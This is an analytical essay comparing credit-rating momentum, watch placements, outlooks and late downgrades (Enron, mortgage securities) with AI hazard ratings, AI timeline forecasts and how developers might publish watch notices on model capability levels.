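Christensen and colleagues found a way to include momentum without giving up the Markov property. They split each of the four ratings from Baa to Caa into a normal state and an "excited" one. A company that falls to Baa enters excited Baa, written Baa*. From there it can:

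- calm down and move to normal Baa;
- rise to a better rating, in its normal state;
- fall to a lower rating, in its excited state;
- default.

The company's future depends only on its present state, but the state now includes some of its history. Nobody can observe when a company leaves the state that marks a recent rating change, because its published rating stays at Baa. Christensen and colleagues therefore guess the transition probabilities, then calculate the expected number of hidden moves of each type, given the published ratings. They use those expected counts to calculate new probabilities and repeat until the estimates settle.

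In the estimates for 1987 to 1991, a company in Baa* had an 8.1% chance of being rated lower or in default a year later, compared with 3.1% for one in normal Baa. It was also about twice as likely to be rated higher, at 4.6% compared with 2.3%. This movement in both directions among excited companies looks more like real turmoil at the companies than a rater avoiding reversals. By contrast, Fledelius and colleagues found that recently downgraded firms at Baa1 were seldom upgraded. The two findings may not conflict, because the studies cover different years and Christensen and colleagues merge Baa1 with two other grades.

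The table shows how excited states changed the estimated number of defaults per million companies in a year.

| Rating | 1987–1991, ordinary model | 1987–1991, with excited states | 1995–1999, ordinary model | 1995–1999, with excited states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aa | 16 | 30 | 0.003 | 0.02 |
| A | 60 | 106 | 0.33 | 2.4 |
| Baa, excited | 513 | 1,150 | 30 | 251 |
| Baa, normal | 513 | 676 | 30 | 12 |

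Christensen and colleagues describe the increase for investment-grade companies as roughly tenfold in the calm years of 1995 to 1999 and twofold in 1987 to 1991, which included a recession. But their figures for the calm years show a seven- to eightfold increase for the top three ratings and for excited Baa, while the estimate for normal Baa fell by more than half.

The estimate for A rises even though A has no excited state, because an A-rated company usually passes through several excited states before it defaults. If each downgrade doubles the rate of the next step, and default is three steps further on, the whole path becomes eight times as likely (2 × 2 × 2).

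These increases are uncertain and would have made little practical difference for A-rated loans. In the calm years, the 95% ranges for A overlap, running from 0.07 to 0.77 defaults per million in the ordinary model and from 0.19 to 9.8 in the model with excited states. Banking regulators had proposed that banks assume at least 300 per million, so a bank with A-rated loans would have used the same figure under either model. Momentum made a larger practical difference at the bottom of the scale. In the same years, the estimated chance of default within a year was 44% in excited Caa and 4% in normal Caa, while the ordinary model gave 17% for both.

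Dos Reis and colleagues object that excited states add many parameters that researchers cannot observe directly. In their alternative, each downgrade raises the company's downgrade rate by an amount that then decays exponentially. This model needs only four extra parameters, and it fits Moody's data much better than the ordinary model, even after a penalty for complexity.

If its rates are yearly, as they appear to be, a downgrade from an investment grade initially adds 0.11 a year to the rate, and this added amount halves every 2.4 months. A downgrade from a speculative grade initially adds 0.22, which halves every five months. The effect that Fledelius and colleagues found took much longer to fade, 20 to 30 months, partly because they measured the time until the gap closed completely rather than the time it took to halve.

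### Why AI hazard ratings might have momentum

A run of worsening changes in AI hazard ratings could have at least three causes, which call for different responses.

**Capability is rising.** *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) summarises the clearest recent evidence, METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Faster progress brings every developer to the next threshold sooner. But a trend that all developers share does not count as momentum in Lando and Skødeberg's test, because λ₀ absorbs it. There is momentum only if a developer that has just moved up is more likely to move up again than another developer at the same level on the same date. This could happen if a stronger model helps its developer build the next one.

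**The rater moves one level at a time.** Suppose the evidence already justifies Critical, but the rater raises the rating from below High to High and waits six months before raising it to Critical. The second change is overdue. An independent panel could check for this by judging whether the evidence at the time of the first change already supported Critical.

**The rater reviews too seldom.** With annual reviews, all changes fall on the review dates. A change for the worse may also lead the rater to review more often, so the next change comes sooner. Researchers should therefore calculate changes per review as well as per unit of time, which they can do only if the rater publishes its affirmations (reviews that leave the rating unchanged).

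OpenAI's cybersecurity rating went from Medium to High and then to Critical, and each change came with a new model. In AISI's later tests, Astra broke into a network that Sol had failed to breach, which is good evidence that capability rose before the last change. The tests do not show whether OpenAI made the earlier change on time.

There is far too little data for a formal test. In the invented set of 12 AI series, those that rose to High spent a total of 3.2 years there and had no moves to Critical, while those that started at High spent 6.8 years there and had one. Researchers would need about 35 moves from High to Critical to have an 80% chance of detecting a threefold difference in the rate of these moves, assuming both groups spent equal time at High.

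### Levels may trend, but revisions should not

A hazard rating can rise year after year without any mistake by the rater. If the rating describes how dangerous the best model is now, and models keep improving, an efficient rater (one that uses all the available evidence) will keep raising it. This year's rating can be correct even if everyone expects next year's to be higher.

The probability of one fixed event is different, because it should already include any expected improvement in models. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that some AI model will cause a specified harm before 2030, and a test next month is equally likely to raise this to 60% or lower it to 20%. The average of the two possible forecasts is 40%, the same as today's. If the forecaster expected next month's forecast to be 60%, today's should already be 60%.

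Efficient revisions therefore average zero, and earlier revisions do not predict the direction of later ones. Rating changes do not have these properties, so a rater who wants outsiders to be able to test whether it updates too slowly should also publish probabilities for fixed events, such as "a model from this developer reaches Critical in biology before 2028".

The deadline has to stay fixed, because the chance of harm "within the next 12 months" covers a different period each month and so can trend like a rating.

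Even with a fixed deadline, a run of small revisions in one direction can be efficient. If an event has a constant monthly chance that adds up to 30% over a year, the forecast that it will happen by the end of that year should fall steadily to 16% after six quiet months. These declines are balanced by the 16% chance that the event happens during those months and the forecast jumps to 100%. A sample limited to events that have not happened yet will include the small declines but not the jumps.

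The economist William Nordhaus proposed a standard test in *Forecasting Efficiency* (1987). If *r*ₜ is the latest revision to a forecast of a fixed event and *r*ₜ₋₁ the one before, the test estimates *b* in

*r*ₜ = *a* + *b* × *r*ₜ₋₁ + error

For an efficient forecaster, both *a* and *b* are zero. A positive *b* means revisions tend to continue in the same direction, as they do when a forecaster reacts too slowly to news. A negative *b* means the forecaster tends to overshoot and then reverse.

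In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021), Augenblick and Rabin compare how much a forecast moves with how much its uncertainty falls. Movement is the sum of the squared revisions. Uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the forecast probability. It is greatest at 50% and zero once the outcome is known. For an efficient forecaster, movement and the fall in uncertainty are equal on average.

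In the test's example, the forecast moves from 40% to either 60% or 20%. Either change is 0.2, so movement is 0.2², or 0.04. Uncertainty starts at 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. It ends at 0.24 if the forecast rises and 0.16 if it falls, for an average of 0.20. Uncertainty therefore falls by 0.04 on average, which equals the movement.

Too much movement suggests that a forecaster overreacts to weak news, and too little suggests slow updating. A forecaster who climbs from 20% to 100% in eight equal steps has a total movement of 0.08, half the initial uncertainty of 0.16. One such climb is only weak evidence of slow updating, because the two quantities have to match only on average over many forecasts.

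### Eight years of AI timeline forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. Two of its members, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, have an unusually long record of dated forecasts. The table gives their median dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the group now defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A median date is the date by which the forecaster thinks AGI is 50% likely to have arrived. The forecasts up to January 2026 come from the group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, and the last row comes from its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*.

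| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | – |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | – |
| November 2020 | 2030 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | – | 2050 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | – |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | – | 2035 |
| December 2024 | – | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
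| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about 1.5 years earlier | about 1.5 years earlier |

Most revisions went in the same direction as the one before. Kokotajlo's median moved earlier four times, later four times and then earlier again. Lifland's moved earlier five times, later twice and then earlier again. These counts ignore repeated forecasts and treat Lifland's January 2026 forecast as unchanged. In 11 of the 15 pairs of successive revisions, the directions matched. If each pair had an even chance of matching, there would be a 6% chance of 11 or more matches.

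That is weak evidence of slow updating. The two forecasters work together and react to the same news, so the 15 pairs are not independent. A version of Nordhaus's regression without the constant *a* gives a *b* of 0.52 for Kokotajlo's forecasts, but leaving out the two 20-year revisions at the start reduces it to 0.21. The group inferred the 2070 and 2050 medians from answers to a question about the chance of human-level AI by 2040. The November 2020 forecast was for a "point of no return" rather than for AGI.

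Median dates are also a poor input for these tests, because the median of an efficient forecast can drift. If AGI had a constant 10% chance of arriving each year, the median date would always be 6.6 years away, so it would move a year later with every year that passed without AGI. Reasonable forecasters could therefore make a run of changes towards later dates, but this drift cannot explain the long runs towards earlier ones.

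Some revisions came from new methods rather than new events. Lifland moved his forecast from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025 partly because the group corrected its forecasting model. In April 2026, by contrast, the group cited newly tested AI models and faster growth in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete.

Forecasts of when an Automated Coder will arrive give a cleaner series for 2026. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful for programming that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it. Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in April. By August it was November 2027, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030 and then to January 2030.

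Kokotajlo's dates imply approximate probabilities for a fixed event, an Automated Coder before the end of 2029. His first median implies about 50%. His August forecast gave a 90% chance by April 2030, which implies about 88% by the end of 2029. If his April forecast implied 70%, total movement was 0.2² + 0.18², or 0.07, while uncertainty fell by 0.14. The forecast therefore moved half as much as efficient updating would require on average. This is consistent with slow updating, but two revisions by a single forecaster could easily produce the same result by chance.

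The August revision also contains a break in the series, because AI Futures Project announced that its forecasts would from then on assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, without delays such as a government slowdown. Some members already assumed this, and the group had not thought much about the issue before. Removing possible delays can only make the expected dates earlier, so researchers should not count that part of the revision as a response to news.

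In November 2026 the forecasts moved again, mainly because of METR's estimate. The new milestone was a Superhuman AI Researcher, the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. By November, everyone who wrote the update thought it likely to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development by a substantial amount. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by then.

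An efficient forecast can still change a lot after a big surprise. It is harder to judge how much of METR's report was news. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the revisions but argues that forecasters should have made many of them months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their own pace of development. His argument has some support, since the group noted in its April update that researchers at AI companies expected automated AI research sooner than the group did. The group gave those claims little weight, which was defensible because employees may exaggerate their company's progress and there was no outside check until METR's report.

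The August update contains another possible cause of delay, which is deference to other forecasters. Surveys of Anthropic's staff implied that the extra coding speed from AI was doubling every 3.6 months. Kokotajlo used a doubling time of five months, partly in deference to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. Averaging in other people's views often makes forecasts more accurate, but it can also delay revisions if forecasters all wait for one another to change first.

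Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that most forecasters underestimated progress over the previous 18 months. This is weaker evidence of inefficiency than it looks from the number of forecasters, because one surprise can make hundreds of people wrong in the same direction. The AI Futures Project's scenario initially overestimated progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, put real progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later at about 75%.

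If METR's report was mostly new information, the group's next revisions to the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2028 should average about zero. If forecasters are still catching up with older evidence, as Mowshowitz's argument implies, the probability should tend to keep rising. Researchers can distinguish these cases only if the group keeps the milestone, the deadline and the assumption of no slowdown the same between updates.

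## Watch placements and outlooks

A downgrade makes another one more likely, and the agencies also warn investors about the next change. In August 2003 S&P gave the American insurance broker Aon a negative outlook, after an earnings report showed profit margins below those of its competitors. In October 2004 regulators announced an investigation into Aon's business practices. S&P downgraded the company and at the same time placed it on watch for another downgrade. Aon settled with the regulators in March 2005, and S&P ended the watch without changing the rating. Micu, Remolona and Wooldridge (2005) present this as a typical sequence in *The price impact of rating announcements*, though they add that Fitch did downgrade Aon after the settlement.

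### The rules at Moody's and S&P

S&P introduced watch placements in 1981 and outlooks in 1986. Moody's, which calls a watch placement a review, began announcing reviews in 1985 and has treated them as formal rating actions since October 1991. The table combines Moody's rules, as described by Hamilton (2006) in *The Information Value of Credit Rating Outlooks*, with the rules that S&P published in 2009. Dang summarises the S&P rules in *Issuer-heterogeneity and time-heterogeneity*, a study of American financial institutions.

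| | Watch placement | Outlook |
|---|---|---|
| Usual trigger | A sudden event whose effect is unclear, such as a merger | A trend that may not last, such as falling profits |
| Chance of a rating change that S&P requires | At least one in two | At least one in three |
| Period | About 90 days | At S&P, up to two years for investment grade and one year for speculative grade; at Moody's, 18 months on average |
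| Who decides at Moody's | A full rating committee | A full rating committee since 2003; before 2002, sometimes just the analyst and a manager |
| How it ends at Moody's | The agency changes or confirms the rating | The agency changes or withdraws the rating, starts a review or assigns a new outlook |

Both signals can be positive or negative. Agencies occasionally leave the direction open, for example when a company's future depends on a court case. During a watch, analysts usually ask the company for more information and talk to its management. If S&P needs more than 90 days, it generally publishes an update.

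A rating that is not on watch can still be downgraded. S&P's rules state that it will not delay a justified change merely to give a warning. Moody's also often downgrades without a watch. *The Economics of Rating Watchlists* (Hirsch and Bannier, 2007) covers 2,435 Moody's downgrades from October 1991 to 2004, of which only 967 followed a watch.

### Why agencies give warnings

Micu and colleagues see watch placements and outlooks as a compromise between market prices, which respond to news at once but are volatile, and ratings, which are steady but often out of date. The researchers read a random sample of 30 negative watch placements and 30 downgrades from 2001 to 2004. Of the watch placements, 60% referred to a recent company announcement, but only 10% of the downgrades mentioned any new development. This suggests that agencies use a watch placement to acknowledge news and change the rating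 only after they have worked out what the news means.

Moody's own explanation puts more weight on stability. According to Cantor and Mann, the agency uses a watch or an outlook instead of changing a rating immediately when there is a substantial chance it would have to reverse the change within about a year. A takeover target usually stays on review until the deal is complete. A company with unusually weak earnings often gets a negative outlook until the rating committee can tell whether the weakness will last.

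In January 2002 Moody's considered shortening its reviews and streamlining or abolishing its outlooks. After more than 35 meetings with investors, borrowers and regulators, it left its practices largely unchanged, and Fons, Cantor and Mahoney (2002) committed the agency to "stable long-term ratings".

These two explanations are compatible, since a watch lets an agency report news while keeping the rating stable. In *Credit Ratings as Coordination Mechanisms*, Boot, Milbourn and Schmeits (2006) go further, claiming that a watch can make the company itself safer, and describe it as an implicit contract. Boot and Milbourn (2002), an early version of the article, describe the steps. The agency notices a problem, asks the management what it will do and puts the rating on watch while the company tries to meet agreed targets by a deadline. The agency may then confirm the rating if the company meets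 the targets or downgrade it if the company does not.

The company has a reason to keep its side of the bargain only if enough investors act on the rating. A simplified version of the model, with invented figures, shows why. A company has to borrow $100 million, and lenders want to break even. The company can choose a safe project that is certain to return $150 million, or a risky one that has an 80% chance of returning $160 million and otherwise returns nothing. Lenders cannot see which project it chooses.

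| What lenders expect | Repayment they ask for | Company's expected profit from the safe project | Company's expected profit from the risky project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe project | $100 million | $50 million | 0.8 × $60 million = $48 million |
| Risky project | $125 million | $25 million | 0.8 × $35 million = $28 million |

The company does best by choosing whichever project the lenders expect, so either expectation proves correct. Suppose that pension funds lend on the safe terms whenever the rating is good, and all other lenders expect the risky project. If the pension funds supply more than 60% of the money, the average repayment falls below $110 million. The safe project is then more profitable, so the other lenders can expect it too. The rating in this model works by getting lenders to expect the same thing, and it contains no private information.

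Some agencies set targets. S&P placed the German energy company E.ON on watch in February 2006 and announced that August that E.ON would need a ratio of cash flow to net debt above 20% to keep a rating in the A category. Boot and Milbourn's own examples, four watches on British Telecom and Deutsche Telekom in 2000, are less convincing. The watches lasted from 105 to 163 days and all ended in downgrades of three or four notches, so if there was a bargain, it failed each time.

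Hirsch and Bannier tested the implicit contract against the simpler idea that agencies use a watch to give themselves more time. If that is a watch's only purpose, they argue, a downgrade should be equally bad news with or without one. If a watch is an implicit contract, agencies will skip it for companies that cannot recover, so direct downgrades should be worse news. Share prices fell by 3.99% relative to the market over the three days around a direct downgrade, and by 2.14% around a downgrade that followed a watch.

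Because shareholders might already have reacted to the start of a watch, Hirsch and Bannier repeated the test over the whole watch period. Direct downgrades still caused a larger fall in share prices than downgrades that followed a watch. But the researchers concede that agencies may simply be using the watch as a finer grade.

They also assume that a watch that only delays a decision would contain no news, which is hard to accept because most reviews for downgrade end in a downgrade. Micu and colleagues found that these reviews moved the price of insurance against default more than any other rating announcement did. Watches probably do put pressure on the company in some cases, such as E.ON's, but news and stability explain most of what the agencies do.

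### What happens after a warning

Hamilton followed 7,431 issuers that Moody's rated between January 1995 and September 2005. The study records each issuer's rating and current signal every month, which gives 266,200 observations, and compares each rating with the issuer's rating a year later.

| Signal | Share of observations | Better rating a year later | Same rating | Worse rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
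| Review for downgrade | 7.2% | 2.9% | 31.2% | 65.9% |
| Negative outlook | 20.0% | 4.6% | 70.9% | 24.5% |
| Stable outlook | 58.7% | 7.8% | 81.6% | 10.6% |
| Positive outlook | 10.3% | 25.3% | 68.1% | 7.6% |
| Review for upgrade | 3.8% | 75.9% | 21.4% | 2.8% |

A review is a strong warning and an outlook is a mild one. Reviews lasted about 90 days on average, as Moody's intends, and negative outlooks lasted about a year. The early data are uneven, with 71% of observations under review in 1995 compared with 4% in 2004. This is probably because Hamilton had to collect the older signals from press releases, and issuers with no news produce few of them.

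Hamilton also reports that 60.9% of Moody's reviews for downgrade ended in a downgrade, and that 73% of issuers under such a review on a monthly observation date received a downgrade within a year.

The gap exists mainly because the 60.9% includes only downgrades made by the end of the review, while the 73% also includes issuers whose rating Moody's confirmed and then lowered a few months later. These later downgrades would explain the whole gap only if Moody's had downgraded about 31% of the issuers not downgraded in the review (12.1 of every 39.1) later in the year. That is somewhat more than the 24.5% for issuers with a negative outlook, so later downgrades probably account for much of the gap but not all.

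The monthly dates also give more weight to long reviews. A 90-day review covers about three of them, while a ten-day review usually falls between two. If long reviews end in a downgrade more often than short ones, the monthly method produces a higher figure. (The 65.9% in the table compares only the start and end of the year, so it misses any downgrade that Moody's had reversed by then.)

An investor who holds a bond under review should use the 73% figure, while the 60.9% figure measures how often Moody's carries out the downgrades it warns of.

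Statistics on warnings can also mislead when they combine different grades. Within a year, 5.5% of all issuers under review for downgrade defaulted, compared with 6.3% of those with a negative outlook, even though a negative outlook is the milder warning. Among B-rated issuers, however, the default rate was 18.1% for those under review and 8.9% for those with a negative outlook. Among Baa-rated issuers, the rates were 1.4% and 0.4%. The order is reversed in the combined figures because Moody's often downgrades its weakest issuers without a review. At Caa, 47.4% of observations had a negative outlook and only 5.8% were under review for downgrade.

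### Do warnings make ratings more accurate?

Hamilton then tested how much the signals help predict default, using the accuracy ratio, which is 1 when ratings rank issuers perfectly and 0 when they do no better than chance. The test moves each rating up or down a few notches according to the issuer's signal, recalculates the ratio, and repeats this for many combinations of notches.

A simple rule of adjusting ratings by two notches for a review and one for an outlook came close to the best result over one, three and five years. Under this rule, an issuer rated Baa2 counts as Baa3 if it has a negative outlook and as Ba1 if it is under review for downgrade. Aldermoor Ferries, rated B+, would have counted as B- from the day it was placed on watch, ten weeks before the agency lowered its rating to B-.

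The one-year accuracy ratio was 0.798 without adjustment. Hamilton reports that the rule raised it to 0.839 when all months are pooled and 0.826 when monthly results are averaged. These two labels look swapped, because even the best combination of notches reached only 0.832 on the pooled data. Either way, the rule closes between a seventh and a fifth of the gap to a perfect ranking.

Hamilton also adjusted for rating history, meaning any upgrade or downgrade in the previous 12 months. The table gives the pooled accuracy ratios for the best-fitting adjustments of each kind.

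| Adjusted for | One year | Three years | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.798 | 0.725 | 0.676 |
| Rating history | 0.803 | 0.727 | 0.677 |
| Reviews and outlooks | 0.830 | 0.750 | 0.704 |
| Both | 0.832 | 0.751 | 0.705 |

Once the signals are included, rating history adds at most 0.002, so most of the information about default risk in a recent downgrade is already in the current signal. This fits a suggestion by Christensen and colleagues, who had no data on outlooks but thought a negative outlook would naturally correspond to their hidden "excited" states.

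Hamilton chose the adjustments in the table after seeing the results, so they may work less well on new data. The simple rule is also only an average. For example, issuers rated Baa2 and under review for downgrade had a one-year default rate of 1.28%, while issuers two notches lower with a stable outlook had a rate of 0.35%. The closest match was four notches lower, at 1.02%.

Dang reached a different conclusion about rating history, using S&P's ratings of American financial institutions from 1984 to 2006. Past downgrades still predicted further ones after Dang controlled for watches and outlooks. In one model that included watch status, a previous downgrade made a fall to speculative grade 784 times as likely, though a ratio that extreme probably rests on very few cases. Dang also found that adding watch status rarely improved forecasts for 2007 to 2010.

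The two studies can both be right, because Hamilton's test predicts defaults and Dang's models predict rating changes. If an agency lowers ratings in small steps, its past downgrades will help predict its next one, even if they don't improve default predictions that already use the signals.

### Alerts and precautionary levels in AI

Google DeepMind's alert thresholds, which sit below its critical capability levels, are an early form of warning. The right gap depends on how fast models improve and how often they are tested. Suppose that scores rise by five points a month, the developer tests every three months, and new safeguards take two months to prepare. A model just under the threshold at one test could be 15 points higher at the next and another 10 points higher before the safeguards are ready. The threshold should therefore be at least 25 points below the critical level, or 50 points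 if progress doubles in speed.

An alert of this kind is harder to suppress than a judgment, because the developer chooses the triggering score in advance. But a score alone provides neither the probability that the model will reach the level nor a deadline for deciding.

OpenAI's August 2026 warning that it could not rule out Critical for Astra comes closest to a credit watch, because it named the model, the category and the direction. But "cannot rule out" is as true of a 5% chance as of a 60% chance, so it is much less informative than S&P's standard for a watch placement, which is at least a one-in-two chance of a rating change.

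Developers also raise levels as a precaution. A credit agency keeps the old rating while it investigates, but Anthropic, with Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI, with ChatGPT agent, applied the higher level before settling whether the models had reached it. In effect, this builds Hamilton's adjustment into the rating. Acting first is sensible when the harm could be irreversible, because a developer can relax safeguards later.

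The drawback is that a precautionary level has no set end date. Fourteen months after ChatGPT agent, OpenAI was still rating a new model, Astra, High in biology only as a precaution. If this had been a watch at S&P, the agency would have had to update investors after 90 days. A record that does not mark such levels as precautionary also makes a possible hazard look like a confirmed one. Raters can avoid both problems by raising the level immediately and publishing a notice of when and how they will decide whether the model belongs there.

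### A watch notice for AI

In an invented example, an outside rater has rated the cybersecurity hazard of a model called Tern 4, with its safeguards off, as High. On 2 March the rater publishes this notice, along with the exact version and tools it tested.

| Entry | General rule | Notice for Tern 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A dated event, preferably from a list published in advance | Tern 4 solved 13 of 20 tasks on the alert test, where the threshold is 12 |
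| Direction | Worsening, easing or uncertain | Worsening, from High to Critical |
| Probability | The chance that evidence will justify the change by the deadline | 40% |
| Deadline | A fixed date | 1 April |
| Closing rule | The results that would change or confirm the level, and what happens if testing is late | Critical if Tern 4 breaks into two of three simulated networks; High if it fails to do so in ten attempts on each; Critical as a precaution if testing is unfinished on 1 April |

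The 40% comes from the rater's records, in which four of the ten earlier models that triggered this alert went on to reach Critical. On 12 March Tern 4 breaks into a network. Five of the ten earlier models had also broken into a network, and three of those five reached Critical, so the rater raises the published figure to 60%. On 20 March Tern 4 breaks into a second network, and the rater raises the model's rating to Critical and closes the notice 12 days early.

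With four successes in only ten earlier models, the 95% confidence interval for the true probability is about 12% to 74%, so the rater should publish the counts as well as the percentage.

Under S&P's minimum probability of one in two, the rater would not have published the notice of 2 March. A lower minimum makes sense for AI if missing a dangerous model does much more harm than a false alarm. The deadline should also be shorter than the 90 days credit agencies allow, since a developer may replace its model within months. If the rater needs an extension, it should publish a new date and a new probability.

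The provision for late testing matters most when developers rate their own models. A credit rating stays the same until the agency finishes its review. If AI raters followed the same rule, a developer could keep a model at a lower level by testing slowly. Raising the level automatically when tests are late removes that advantage, but the record must separate these increases from those based on evidence. Otherwise a missed deadline would count as a correct prediction. Similarly, if the developer withdraws Tern 4 on 15 March, before the tests are complete, the rater should close the notice as unresolved rather than as a confirmation of High.

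The kind of bargain that Boot and colleagues describe would not work well for ratings of a model's hazard without safeguards. A company on watch can sell assets and repay debt, but a developer cannot easily make a finished model less capable, and adding safeguards would not change such a rating. The bargain suits ratings of the risk that remains after safeguards. A rater could, for instance, give a developer 60 days to fix the isolation of its test network or receive a worse rating. The rater would have to be independent of the developer, and enough customers, insurers or regulators would have to act on the rating.

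Outlooks need to change more than watches do. A negative outlook from Moody's stands out because most issuers have a stable one. If AI capability keeps rising, nearly every developer would have a worsening outlook, and the label would no longer distinguish between them. An AI outlook should therefore give a probability and a date, such as a 35% chance that one of a developer's models reaches Critical in biology by the end of 2027.

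## Late downgrades

Agencies have sometimes downgraded a borrower only after investors had lost most of their money. These downgrades have different causes and remedies, though critics call them all late. To tell the causes apart, a researcher needs to know when the facts arose, when the rater could have learned them and when the rating changed.

| What went wrong | How to recognise it | What would help |
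|---|---|---|
| The rater reacted late | It had the facts, or could easily have got them, and left the rating alone | More frequent reviews |
| The first rating was wrong | The evidence on the day of the first rating already justified a worse grade | A better method, applied to old ratings as well as new ones |
| Somebody hid the facts | The rater asked reasonable questions and got false answers | Rights of inspection and penalties for lying |

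### Enron, October to December 2001

Moody's and S&P rated Enron, a Houston energy trading company, investment grade until four days before its bankruptcy. Enron was the seventh-largest corporation in the United States when it collapsed. Many of the dates below come from the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Enron's Credit Rating* (2003), a staff report on the bankers who lobbied Moody's.

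| Date in 2001 | Moody's | S&P | Fitch | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 October | Baa1 | BBB+ | BBB+ | Enron draws all $3 billion of its bank credit line |
| 29 October | Baa2 | BBB+ | BBB+ | Moody's downgrades |
| 1 November | Baa2 | BBB | BBB+ | S&P downgrades |
| 5 November | Baa2 | BBB | BBB- | Fitch downgrades |
| 8 November | Baa2 | BBB | BBB- | Enron admits overstating its earnings; Moody's halts a downgrade to speculative grade |
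| 9 November | Baa3 | BBB- | BBB- | Enron and its rival Dynegy announce a merger |
| 28 November | B2 | B- | CC | The merger fails |
| 2 December | – | – | – | Bankruptcy |

Deception explains much of the rating agencies' failure to downgrade Enron before October. Enron had overstated its earnings by more than half a billion dollars since 1997. Agency officials told Congress that Enron executives had misled them about partnerships that concealed huge debts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Rating Firms Say Enron Misled Them*.

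This defence is only partly convincing. A Senate press release, *Report Reveals "Systemic and Catastrophic Failure" of Financial Oversight in Enron Case*, calls the agencies "dismally lax" and criticises them for accepting whatever Enron told them. S&P's analysts admitted that they had not read Enron's proxy statement, which companies send to shareholders before a meeting. Enron's proxy statements disclosed dealings with partnerships run by its finance chief. These disclosures gave analysts good reason to ask questions, though they did not reveal the fraud.

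Deception explains much less of what happened in November. On the evening of 7 November, a Moody's committee decided to lower Enron to speculative grade. Its members believed that Enron could not stay investment grade without its planned merger with Dynegy, and that the draft agreement gave Dynegy too many ways to back out. Moody's told Enron of the decision at about eight the next morning. Enron replied that it might receive up to $1 billion in new equity, and Moody's held back its press release.

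The heads of J.P. Morgan Chase then called Debra Perry, the Moody's director in charge, and a senior Citigroup executive called Moody's chief executive. Perry told the Senate staff that bankers so senior had never contacted her about another company's rating. J.P. Morgan Chase planned to provide extra capital and asked Citigroup to do the same. The Senate staff concluded that Moody's changed its mind because of new information like this, not because of improper pressure.

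Even so, Moody's took another 20 days to make a downgrade it had been about to announce. Simple arithmetic suggests that the investment-grade rating was too generous during that time. Suppose Enron had a 60% chance of defaulting within a year without the merger and almost none with it. If the merger was 70% likely, the overall chance of default was 0.3 × 0.6, or 18%, which is about six times the average for B-rated companies. The merger would have had to be about 99% likely to bring the risk down to the BB average of 0.56%.

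Moody's had a difficult choice because its rating affected Enron's odds of default. A downgrade to speculative grade would have ended the merger, and some of Enron's contracts treated it as a default or required large cash deposits. Enron's former president told the staff that its business model did not "exist below investment grade". Enron's situation resembled Manso's case of a company for which either a lenient or a harsh rating can prove accurate.

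On 9 November, Fitch warned investors about Enron without lowering its grade. According to its Senate testimony, Fitch marked the rating as "Evolving", meaning that it could move either way, and said it expected to cut Enron to a highly speculative grade if the merger failed. Enron's share price was a clearer warning. It fell to $8.41 on 8 November and was just over a dollar on the day of the final downgrades, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Rating the Raters*.

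### Mortgage securities, 2006 to 2008

A mortgage security pays investors from the monthly payments on a large pool of home loans. Between 2000 and 2007, Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of these securities, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*. Moody's also rated $736 billion of collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), many of which repackaged mortgage securities.

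Mortgage defaults began to rise sharply in 2006, but the agencies kept most of their ratings until mid-2007, according to Levin and Coburn's *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), the report of a Senate investigation. On 10 July 2007 Moody's downgraded 399 securities backed by subprime loans (loans to borrowers with poor credit), and S&P put 612 on watch. On 30 January 2008 S&P downgraded or put on watch more than 8,000 mortgage securities and CDO slices. Over 90% of the AAA subprime securities issued in 2006 and 2007 eventually fell to speculative grade.

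That percentage alone does not prove the first ratings were wrong. Suppose 1,000 securities each have a 1% chance of failing. If they fail independently, about ten will fail, and 900 failures are practically impossible. But if they all depend on national house prices, there may be a 1% chance that nearly all fail together. The agencies made roughly this defense, arguing that few people had foreseen such a deep fall in house prices.

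Better evidence comes from how the agencies produced the ratings. Levin and Coburn found that from 2004 to 2007 the agencies' models lacked adequate data on how high-risk loans, such as subprime and interest-only mortgages, would perform. This gap was knowable on the day of the first rating, before house prices fell. So the first ratings were poorly founded, even if the crash was also worse than a good model would have predicted.

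By 2006 both agencies had revised their models, but they did not use the new models to re-evaluate securities they had already rated. For about a year, an old security could keep a rating that an identical new one might not have received. Credit researchers would classify the original grade as a wrong first rating and the year's delay as a late reaction.

### How researchers measure lag

Two famous failures cannot show whether ratings are usually late. *Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2013) compared Moody's with Rapid Ratings, a small agency that charges the users of its ratings instead of the companies it rates. It found that Moody's ratings were more stable but slower to show a rising risk of default.

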